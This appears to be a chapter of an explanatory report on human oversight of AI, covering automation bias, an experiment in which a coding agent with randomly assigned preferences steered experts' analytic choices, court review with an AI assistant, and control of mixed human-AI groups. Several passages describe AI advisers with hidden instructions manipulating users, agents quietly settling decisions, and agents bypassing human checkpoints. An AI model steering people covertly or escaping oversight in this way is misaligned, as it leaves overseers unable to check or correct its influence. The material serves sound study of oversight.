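Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Three people, each of whom would get 70 right alone, answer the same questions after seeing the AI's advice. The table uses invented numbers.

| Person | Right advice rejected (underreliance) | Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | Wrong advice rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
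| Trusting | 1 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 81 |
| Suspicious | 18 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 76 |
| Discerning | 4 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 86 |

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the advice means giving the other answer, so every rejection either corrects an error or creates one:

final score = AI's score + wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected

The trusting and the discerning person both achieve complementarity, because they score higher than both the 70 they would get alone and the AI's 80. But the trusting person catches only 10% of the AI's errors, while the suspicious person catches 70% and still does worse than the AI alone. Complementarity is therefore a poor test of whether someone is a good check on an AI system.

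The same discerning person also becomes less useful as the AI improves. This person rejects half of the AI's wrong advice and 5% of its right advice. If the AI got 96 of 100 questions right, the person would correct two errors and introduce about five, for a final score of about 93.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The last five rows of the table compare the combination with either the people or the AI, whichever did better alone.

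| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice clearly helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

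In deciding tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, while in creating tasks they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creating tasks, and chance could explain their average gain, but not the difference between the two kinds of task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creating works better because the work divides naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most deciding tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain in those experiments (0.22) was too uncertain to show whether dividing the work helps.

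Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. One group of researchers tested the same AI set-up on three tasks, with 73% accuracy on each. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. In another, they identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

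This is a concern for human oversight because AI systems now outperform people at more tasks than they did in 2023. If the pattern still holds, giving people the final say will lower accuracy more often. But the results varied so widely that the average can't reliably predict how any particular system will perform. People also had the final say in more than 95% of the combinations, so the experiments provide little evidence about other arrangements. The analysis didn't cover tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, or reasons for keeping a person involved other than measured performance.

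Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, and argue that it would probably have favoured studies in which the combination succeeded. But comparing the combination with the higher of two measured averages slightly understates its relative performance, because chance helps determine which average is higher.

### Expert judgment and wrong advice

A stricter measure of automation bias counts only the right answers that wrong advice overturned, because wrong advice does no harm if the person would have made the same mistake without it. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, once alone and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but the rate of automation bias on this measure was 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it appeared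 to make the consequences worse. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their own ability depended less on the AI.

However, skilled people can also do worse with a computer's advice. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled caught fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion. These readers may have been reassured when the computer left an area unmarked, much as some clinicians seem to have read a withheld prediction as a sign of good health.

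Experts can also give a machine too little weight. Researchers asked 372 Danish family doctors to estimate a patient's risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their estimates less than an equivalent rapid test did, according to DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026).

### An adviser with randomly assigned preferences

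Measuring overreliance requires a right answer, but many expert decisions don't have one. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of such decisions. The trial recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, who use data to work out whether one thing causes another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, which had to decide whether to extend or discontinue a subsidised advice service for farms. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%.

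The analysis required four choices before the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, both of which were defensible in each case:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison between farms | Their productivity, adjusted for other differences | The change in their productivity over time |
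| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |

For each choice and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

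Across the four analytical choices, participants picked the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Coin flips set the agent's preferences, so it cannot simply have been recommending what each participant already wanted.

When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. But on 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. On 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants therefore probably had no opinion yet, and much of the agent's influence may have come from supplying one.

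Participants' later explanations rarely revealed this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Repeating a good argument doesn't prove that someone followed the agent blindly, because a person who thought it over and agreed would repeat it too. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their explanations were poor evidence of where those decisions had come from.

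People gave similarly unreliable accounts in a much older kind of experiment. The Transmitter describes one in which changing a property's asking price shifted estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it.

### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent's stated preference had a weaker effect on whether participants recommended extending or discontinuing the service. It raised the probability of a given recommendation by 17 percentage points, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). The same is true of a 23-point effect on how often participants recommended a policy that did not fit their own estimate (p = 0.110).

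The four earlier choices may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned for those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The choice of measure or method can move the estimated gain above or below the board's threshold, so an agent could influence a decision without recommending anything. With only 50 participants, the 82% figure may be too high.

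Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, so registering late weakens that protection. The 72-point effect would still appear under most reasonable analyses, but the late registration is another reason for caution about the 17-point effect.

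The trial had other limits. It used one task, and its participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years of experience or less. The instructions also made the agent argue for one side, which an ordinary agent may do less consistently. Participants with more experience or education were not reliably less likely to follow the agent, but a study of 50 people could easily miss a modest difference.

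People might have done worse without the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses by a separate group working without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% for people using the agent. The median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so differences between the people may explain some of the gap.

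### Following advice that isn't wrong

Someone who follows the agent on every one of these choices has committed no overreliance, because none of the advice was wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues instead ask how far experts defer, meaning how far they let the agent settle a question that was theirs to decide. (This is different from a machine deferring a case to a person.)

Deferring to the AI can be sensible. An analyst with no view on how to weight the farms loses little by taking an honest suggestion, and can spend the time looking for real errors. But other people treat the analyst's signature as evidence of independent judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. A colleague who reviews the analysis for mistakes won't discover that the AI chose the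 weights, since the code and calculations may be correct.

A dishonest agent could exploit the same habit. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an option the researchers had designed to be inferior. These advisers raised the odds of people preferring such an option by roughly five to eight times, yet more than three quarters of participants still called them helpful. Asking users whether they are satisfied would therefore be a poor way to detect an adviser working against them.

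Deference also matters more when many teams use one model. Suppose 100 teams study the same question, and analysts working alone would split evenly between two defensible methods. Readers would see from the split that experts disagree. If every team used an agent that preferred the same method, and teams followed that preference 86% of the time, about 86 teams would choose that method. Over four such choices, about 55% of teams would match the agent's preference on all four (0.86⁴), compared with about 6% if they chose by coin flip. This assumes the choices are independent.

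Readers could easily mistake this agreement for the result of many independent judgments. Adding more teams would not help, because the same preference would influence them too. The risk remains even when nobody assigns preferences to the agent, which chose the same five options in 91% of runs when Herdağdelen and colleagues gave it none. They warn that such false consensus could also weaken AI safety research, for example if people testing a model let a similar model decide what to measure.

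### Court reviewers who caught most of the AI's mistakes

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a July 2026 study of requests for court judgments against people who fail to respond, had a much more encouraging result. The requests were filed in Los Angeles by companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, but the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers examined.

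The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case to decide whether each of seven requirements was met. The published figures imply the following totals.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirements caught | 67 of 89 (75%) | 75 of 89 (84%) |
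| Met requirements wrongly rejected | About 144 of 1,339 (11%) | About 76 of 1,339 (6%) |
| Average time per requirement | About 49 seconds | About 37 seconds |

The catch rate rose while the false alarm rate fell, so the students became better at telling good requests from bad ones, not just more suspicious. The evidence on false alarms is stronger, because six of the eight extra catches came from a single requirement, that a company must not ask for more than it had claimed in its original complaint.

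Students with the assistant were also one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. That advantage could be due to chance, but even matching the assistant would have been better than the average result Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was stronger than the person. Overreliance still caused a few errors on each requirement.

Real court staff have more experience than the students but less time, so the benefit could be larger or smaller in practice. Every student also received a checklist, which the court does not normally use and which may have improved the unaided reviews.

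### Why the students did better than the analysts

The two results are compatible, because a person can catch most of an assistant's factual mistakes and still adopt most of its preferences. The assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so a student who followed it in 86% of cases would not have been following it too often.

Some of the conditions that helped the students would not have helped the analysts. A student who doubted the date of a debtor's last payment could check it in the court file, but the analysts could not have used the cooperative's data to settle whether to count yield per hectare or per unit of cost.

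The students' task also differed from the analysts'. The assistant's screen presented each requirement as a separate question, and the students only had to answer it. The analysts' choices came up while they were producing a report, with the agent doing much of the work, so they could easily have missed that there was a choice to make.

The students saw the assistant's recommendation beside each requirement, so seeing advice early doesn't explain the difference. It isn't clear which of these conditions matters most, because neither study varied them one at a time.

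Expertise may help more when there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less of the test as a result.

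### Answering first and forced pauses

An organisation that records people's answers before they see advice can measure how often the advice changes those answers, and whether for better or worse. But answering first may not stop people from abandoning a right answer. Wrong advice overturned some of the pathology experts' correct judgments, even though they had worked without AI support in one part of the experiment. In the farming trial, most participants switched sides when the agent disagreed with them.

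Answering before seeing the advice also takes time. If the law students had first needed 49 seconds to judge each requirement alone, their reviews would have taken at least a third longer than the assisted ones. An organisation could limit the extra time by asking for a first answer only on a random sample of cases and on those where an error would do the most harm.

People working with an AI agent should probably write their first answer where the agent can't read it. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own, but the agent might then adapt its work to that view. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that giving a coding agent a belief pushed its data analysis towards that belief, even when nobody asked for a particular result. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a more limited effect when researchers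 told two agents to look for defensible results that supported a hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely changed, but one agent's overall verdict changed.

The case for forced pauses is weaker. Waiting did not correct people's tendency to miss rare targets in visual searches, and freelancers who spent about 20 minutes researching each AI answer still did no better than the AI. Extra time might make rushed people's mistakes less serious, since the pathology experts' mistakes appeared to be worse under time pressure. But a ten-second pause before each legal requirement would have used most of the 13 seconds the court assistant saved. Reviewers probably need something useful to do during a pause, such as opening the original document.

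### Explanations and arguments for both sides

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Opposite effects may be cancelling out in that average. The court study cites research in which general explanations of an AI system's reasoning increased overreliance, and other research in which explanations reduced it by helping people check the answer against evidence. The fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind found a similar contrast between showing people quotations and showing them the AI's verdicts.

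The court assistant followed this approach. It first picked out quotations and tables from the case files. Software then confirmed that each one appeared in the original, and the model wrote its recommendation from those that did. Users could open the original page and see the passage highlighted. The assistant made reviews faster and more accurate, but the experiment did not test it without quotations, so it can't show how much they contributed. Quotations are less useful when the problem is that something is missing from the file.

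Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest case for each option when more than one is defensible. In their trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it, so presenting each case would at least show people that they had a choice to make. How much it would reduce deference is unknown, because every agent in the trial argued for one side. The debate experiments give only modest grounds for hope, and they used questions with right answers. Reading two arguments also takes longer than reading one, and an agent might argue better for the option it favours.

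Turner proposes standing instructions that tell an agent to point out such choices and explain why an analyst might choose differently. Before he signs an analysis, he also wants to know how the alternatives would change his conclusions. An agent can often work that out with little effort. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses, and if the advice service passed the board's threshold in all of them, it would hardly matter whose preferences had settled the method. If it passed in only nine, the analyst would have to decide which versions to believe and defend that decision to the board. The analyst should report all 16, because someone who can produce them so easily could otherwise report only the one that gives the desired answer.

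## How mixed groups share information and assign roles

In a mixed group, several people and one or more AI systems work on the same decision. Each person sees part of the work and relies on the others for the rest, whereas an analyst working with one agent can, with enough time, look at everything the agent produced. Whether anyone in the group can catch an error or overrule a system therefore depends on how the group shares information and who assigns the work.

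### Memory, attention and reasoning

Much of the theory started with research on couples. The psychologist Daniel Wegner noticed that close partners divide what they have to remember. One might keep track of the bills and the other of the family's medical history, and each knows what to ask the other. He called this a transactive memory system, and later researchers found that work teams with a good one tend to perform better.

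In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to groups that include AI. They propose a research field called Collective Human-Machine Intelligence, based on a "transactive systems model" with three parts. Each part requires members to know something about one another and use it to coordinate.

| System | What members need to know | Signs that it works | What AI could do |
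|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Who knows what | Members specialise and trust each other's expertise | Direct a question to the person who can answer it |
| Attention | Who is busy, and with what | Bursts of quick replies between stretches of separate work | Show everyone's workload and progress |
| Reasoning | What each member wants, and which goals matter most | Members work hard and feel committed to the group | Notice flagging effort and prompt the group to discuss its goals |

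Suppose a team is responding to a chemical spill. The team's memory fails if nobody realises the chemist knows which substances react with water. Its attention fails if everyone knows this but nobody notices that she has been on the phone for ten minutes. Its reasoning fails if half the team is trying to contain the spill while the other half thinks evacuation comes first.

AI can also damage these systems. Gupta and Anita Woolley, who developed the original model, tested a digital dashboard that tracked what each team member knew. It made small teams, whose members could have kept track without it, perform worse. Software that assigns all the work carries a similar risk, since members no longer need to pay attention to each other and may lose motivation. Gupta and colleagues also warn that agents may serve goals their designers chose, such as profit. If people can't influence those goals,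 the agents will shape the group's thinking without being influenced in return.

There is little direct evidence on how the model works with current AI. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of intensive-care teams that had access to an AI diagnostic agent. The teams proposed more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already strong. Oversight depends on people speaking up, so the agent may have been least useful to the weaker teams, which most needed help. According to *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), researchers have yet to show how transactive memory works in practice between people and generative AI.

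*When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) hypothesizes that software developers who ask an AI instead of a colleague may gradually lose track of who on their team knows what. That would hurt oversight as well as productivity, because a developer who doubts an AI's answer needs to know which colleague could check it.

### Groups as layered networks

Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, describe a mixed group as a network. The people and AI agents are its nodes, and the relationships between them are its links. The same nodes appear in three layers:

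- The cognition layer contains thinking, remembering and deciding, which nobody can observe directly.
- The information layer contains the messages that members exchange.
- The physical layer contains their contact with each other in the material world.

Events in one layer can cause events in another. For example, a robot finds a blocked road and sends a message about it, and the commander changes the evacuation plan. Someone who later reads only the message log will see the robot's report but not why the commander acted on it.

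Cui and Yasseri write that AI can be an assistant, a teammate, a coach, a manager or a partner with a physical body. They also ask how to count AI members, since several agents running on one language model may not be separate members in any useful sense. A team with five such agents could look more diverse than it is.

This framework organises research better than it predicts what a group will do. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) try to add predictions in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*. Their main idea is that the effect of a position in the network depends on whether a person or an AI holds it. An AI in the central position passes messages quickly, which helps with easy problems but may make the group settle too early on a poor answer to a hard one. A person in that position slows the group down, but may notice something odd and can take responsibility for the result.

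They also distinguish two jobs a person can do at the edge of a group of AI agents. A gatekeeper controls what goes in and out, while a supervisor checks the results. Neither job is much use alone, because agents can keep making mistakes with good information, and checking their results does little good if they never receive the information they need.

The connection between people and AI is often the network's bottleneck. Network theorists measure a bottleneck by dividing the capacity of the links across it by the number of members on the smaller side. If three people work with five agents, and the links between the two sides can carry six useful messages a minute, the measure is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. Adding 20 more agents leaves it at 2, because the people are still the smaller side and can't read any faster. If this is the tightest bottleneck in the network, halving its capacity roughly doubles the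 minimum time the whole group needs to work out a shared answer.

Oversight happens at this same bottleneck, so a manager who wants a faster group will be tempted to let the agents bypass it. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest checkpoints where the agents must wait for people. Otherwise, agents that exchange messages in seconds may agree on a plan before anyone has considered the alternatives.

Most of these predictions are conjectures. The table separates them from designs that researchers have tried with people.

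| Design | Tested with people? | Result or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard showing who knows what | Yes | Small teams did worse |
| Bots that add some randomness to a human network | Yes | People coordinated faster |
| AI that changes who is connected to whom | Yes | People cooperated more |
| Steering assistance for pairs of drivers | Yes | Drivers gave way to each other less |
| AI in the central position | No | The group agrees faster, but too early on hard problems |
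| Gatekeeper or supervisor, chosen to suit the likeliest failure | No | The group performs better than with the wrong role |
| Checkpoints at human speed | No | People have time to explore alternatives |

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), describes a driving experiment that Shirado and colleagues published in 2023. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate over several rounds. Steering assistance discouraged them from taking turns to give way, even after the researchers switched the assistance off. A tool that helps each person can therefore weaken cooperation between people, and testing one person with one AI would not reveal this.

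The share of AI members may also affect how well a team works. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which teams with a minority of humans had less trust and weaker shared knowledge. Low trust and weak shared knowledge tend to go with worse performance, especially when members depend heavily on one another.

### An emergency response in a shared workspace

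*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a mixed group that responds to chemical spills in a city. The preprint has serious problems. It still calls one figure a "placeholder". The six authors list six different universities but share one email domain, and the first author's address contains someone else's name. Many of the citations are about unrelated subjects, such as recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals. The experiment had six participants, and the preprint reports no significance tests. Its results deserve very little weight, but the design is specific enough to show where people could gain or lose control.

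The team consists of an incident commander, a chemical specialist, a logistics officer and five AI agents. They all use a shared workspace, which is a database of places, vehicles, tasks, team members and past events. In the preprint's main example, a second explosion happens 28 minutes into the emergency:

1. An AI agent combines sensor readings, emergency calls and social media posts, and creates a record of the new incident. The three people receive an alert, so they don't have to read every report.
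2. Software divides the response into tasks. It assigns a simulation of the chemical cloud to an AI agent and the risk assessment to the specialist.
3. The logistics officer overrules the software and moves two hazardous-materials teams to the new incident. Any of the three people can refuse a task, give it to someone else or take it away from an agent.
4. The specialist and the simulation agent add their findings to the workspace. Another agent combines them into a plan.
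5. The commander approves the plan at once, because the screen shows that the specialist's validation is included.

The design also has a procedure for disagreement. An agent must submit its answer with a confidence score, a reason and links to its evidence. A person who rejects the answer chooses a label, such as "outdated data" or "ethical concern", and can write a correction. The workspace keeps both sides of the exchange, and the task goes back into the queue with any correction attached. An investigator could later see who objected and why, which is hard to reconstruct from an ordinary chat.

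This procedure covers only people's objections to AI. The commander makes the final strategic decisions, but the preprint gives no rule for conflicting orders from the specialist and the logistics officer about the same crew.

The commander's quick approval is also less reassuring than it looks. The specialist had assessed the risk, but an AI agent wrote the plan. A mark showing that the specialist had checked one part could easily lead the commander to believe the specialist had checked the whole plan.

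The rule for assigning work has a mathematical flaw. Each task has a list of the skills it needs, scored from 0 to 1, and each team member has a matching list of abilities. The software compares the two lists with cosine similarity:

match = (C · R) ÷ (|C| × |R|)

Here C is the member's list of abilities and R is the task's list of requirements. The formula compares the proportions of the two lists, not the size of the numbers in them. Suppose a task needs only chemistry. A beginner who scores 0.2 in chemistry and 0 in logistics gets a perfect match of 1. An expert who scores 0.9 in chemistry and 0.5 in logistics gets about 0.87. The software would therefore choose the beginner, unless workload limits changed the result or a person stepped in.

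Melih and colleagues report an average of 31.5 simulated casualties with the shared workspace and 112.9 when the commander could only accept or reject a complete AI plan. People without AI averaged 185.4, and AI without people averaged 240.1. The accept-or-reject arrangement was a weak comparison because the agents had to start again whenever the commander refused a plan. The preprint doesn't give the order in which participants tried the arrangements, so practice could also explain some of the difference.

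The preprint also lists the number of human overrides among its measures but never reports it. That number would have shown whether people overruled the software, though not whether they used that power well.

### Teammate or tool?

Melih and colleagues call people and AI agents "peers", even though only people can overrule an assignment. Gonzalez and colleagues also support human-AI teams but claim less. They use "team" to mean members who depend on each other to reach a shared goal, and say that this doesn't imply human-like agency. They want people to keep authority over important decisions.

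The best argument for treating AI as a teammate is that fixed roles keep members from using all their abilities. Unlike a tool that waits for questions, an AI teammate could tell a commander that two orders conflict, ask which comes first, or argue against a plan that everyone else likes. Gonzalez and colleagues cite experimental systems in which interventions like these helped groups find possibilities they had overlooked.

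Studies disagree on whether mixed teams outperform all-human teams. Cui and Yasseri cite research in which mixed teams scored higher and had better situation awareness. Gupta and colleagues cite a larger body of research in which all-human teams did better because they shared information more efficiently. Much of that research used agents that were far worse at conversation than current models, so mixed teams' disadvantage may have shrunk. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for their position comes from laboratory studies, prototypes and small deployments.

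Critics of treating AI as a peer think it should remain a tool under human direction. One of the best known, Ben Shneiderman, who studies how people use computers, objects that peer status blurs responsibility. If a commander and an AI agent make a decision as equals and people die, only the commander can answer for it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, adds in *Can AI Make the Team?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that the word "partner" encourages people to think of AI as human. He recommends treating its output as valuable input but not trusting it blindly.

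Some experiments support the critics. Yasseri and colleagues describe research in which people cooperated less with partners they knew were machines, and felt less guilty about exploiting them. Delegating a task to a machine can also make dishonesty easier, because the machine may carry out instructions that a human helper would refuse. In another experiment, participants who missed out on an award judged an AI manager especially harshly if it had been presented as female, although its presented gender had no bearing on how well it worked.

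But calling AI a tool doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Etzioni himself describes courts that gave AI too much influence over sentencing and doctors who gave it too little weight. The experiments on cooperation and AI managers don't show whether people would catch more of a system's mistakes if they thought of it as a tool.

Both sides want people to make the important decisions, so they disagree less about authority than their vocabulary suggests. In practice, they disagree about how much an AI should do without being asked. An agent that interrupts to report a conflict may strengthen oversight, but if it resolves the conflict itself, it may take a decision away from people without their knowing there was one to make.

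A system's official role is also a poor guide to its power. Yasseri and colleagues give the example of an AI that recommends how to divide work. In one organisation, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to follow them. In another, the recommendations take effect by default and staff have to justify any change. The same AI has much more authority in the second organisation. Employees there might follow it even if they distrust it, so a survey of their trust wouldn't show how much control they had lost.

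### Who controls the group

Four powers largely determine whether people stay in control of a mixed group, whatever they call its AI members.

Whoever turns a broad goal into a list of tasks also decides what the group will ignore. In the emergency design, an AI planner and a person often do this together. If neither adds "check the school", nobody will receive that task, and there will be no assignment to overrule. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and limits while AI tracks them and points out conflicts. People should also be able to add a task at any time.

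An AI that controls who sees what can influence a group more than any single member could, according to Hemmatian and colleagues. In the emergency design, the agent that combines incoming reports has this control. If it mistakes a report of the second explosion for a duplicate report of the first, the specialist and the commander can both do their jobs correctly and still not learn of the second explosion. They would need access to the original reports, and somebody would need to check a sample of those the agent merged or left out.

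People keep more control if a task assignment takes effect only after someone accepts it, but a busy team can't discuss every task. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on when a case must go to a person and which critical actions need more than one member's agreement. If both members are AIs, the second may add little protection because they could make the same mistake. The team should also make it as easy to change an assignment as to accept it.

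The emergency design lets people take a task away from an AI agent, but the preprint describes no command for suspending the agent altogether. Suspending an agent would also be hard if nobody else could do its work. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems that can fall back to people working alone. People would have to practise working this way. Removing one agent may not be enough, since copies of it could be doing other jobs in the same group.

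People can lose their role in a group without anyone formally removing them. The emergency software could gradually give the specialist fewer tasks even though she keeps the right to overrule it, much as a router could send reviewers fewer cases.

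## How mixed groups combine their judgments

When members of a mixed group disagree, the group needs a way to settle on one answer. It can count votes, average estimates, give some members more weight than others, or have everyone talk it over. All of these can make a group more accurate than its members, but they can also prevent the one person who noticed an error from correcting it.

### Why pooling works and when it fails

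Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always err together, the vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as one judge.

Most groups are only partly independent. If the three judges share one answer in 60% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 83.8% of the time, so the group gets only 40% of the gain that full independence would give.

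Voting also lowers accuracy when each judge is usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time. Judges can be wrong more often than right when they have all seen the same wrong AI verdict, as in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments.

The idea that a group's majority vote can correct its members' errors goes back to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The theorem assumes that judges are equally competent, that they are independent, and that they disagree only about what is true. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that these assumptions rarely hold.

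A similar rule applies to averages, for example when several judges estimate the probability of a bleed. If each estimate has variance σ² and any two have correlation r, the average of n estimates has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The table shows what share of a single judge's variance remains.

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
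| 5 | 20% | 36% | 68% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 60% | 100% |

The variance of the average never falls below r × σ², however many judges join. Two judges with a correlation of 0.2 do at least as well as any number with a correlation of 0.6, provided all the judges are equally good individually. Running one model a hundred times and averaging the results removes most of the random variation between runs, but not the errors the model makes every time. The formula also leaves out shared bias. If every judge overestimates a risk by ten points, their average is also ten points too high.

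Adding different models to a group usually helps more than adding copies of the same model. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models included the right diagnosis among their top five in 59.0% of cases on average, while groups of three did so in 75.3%. The gain persisted when GPT-4, the best model, was excluded, with single models averaging 54.6% and groups of three 70.0%.

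### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and models

People may add still more, because their errors differ from the models'. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They used 40,762 responses from 3,669 qualified doctors, most of them still in training. Five language models each listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. Each case's author had supplied the correct diagnosis, and an editorial board had checked it.

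Software first matched different wordings of the same diagnosis, such as "HIV disease" and "HIV infection". It then gave each diagnosis a score of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by the weight of whoever proposed it. The diagnosis with the highest total came first on the group's list. Here is an invented example:

| Diagnosis | Doctor A (weight 1) | Doctor B (weight 1) | Model (weight 1.2) | Total |
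|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 1st: 1.0 | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Pneumonia | 2nd: 0.5 | Not listed | 1st: 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Heart failure | Not listed | 1st: 1.0 | Not listed | 1.0 |

The clot wins although only one of the three put it first.

Zöller and colleagues learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Being right increased a member's weight, and increased it more if the others were wrong. In a group of three, a member who was right gained 2/3 if both others were wrong, 1/3 if one was wrong, and nothing if neither was. All doctors shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

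Four of the five models beat the average doctor, and the five combined beat 85% of doctors. Even so, adding one doctor improved every model's results, and adding doctors improved the combined results of all five. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

Each model missed the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five doctors listed it in 55% to 65%. Models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when both were wrong. When a doctor and a model both erred, they usually named different diseases, so support for wrong answers was split while support for the right one added up. This split can't happen on a yes-or-no question, where any two judges who are wrong must give the same answer.

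The gain may be smaller in a real clinic. Zöller and colleagues regard it as an upper bound because the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value and left out many common, simple ones. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also far behind current ones. Doctors improved the best model least, so they may add less to today's models. But the study shows that people who are worse than a machine on average can still correct many of its errors, provided their independent answers are included in the pool.

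### When an AI confirms a wrong answer

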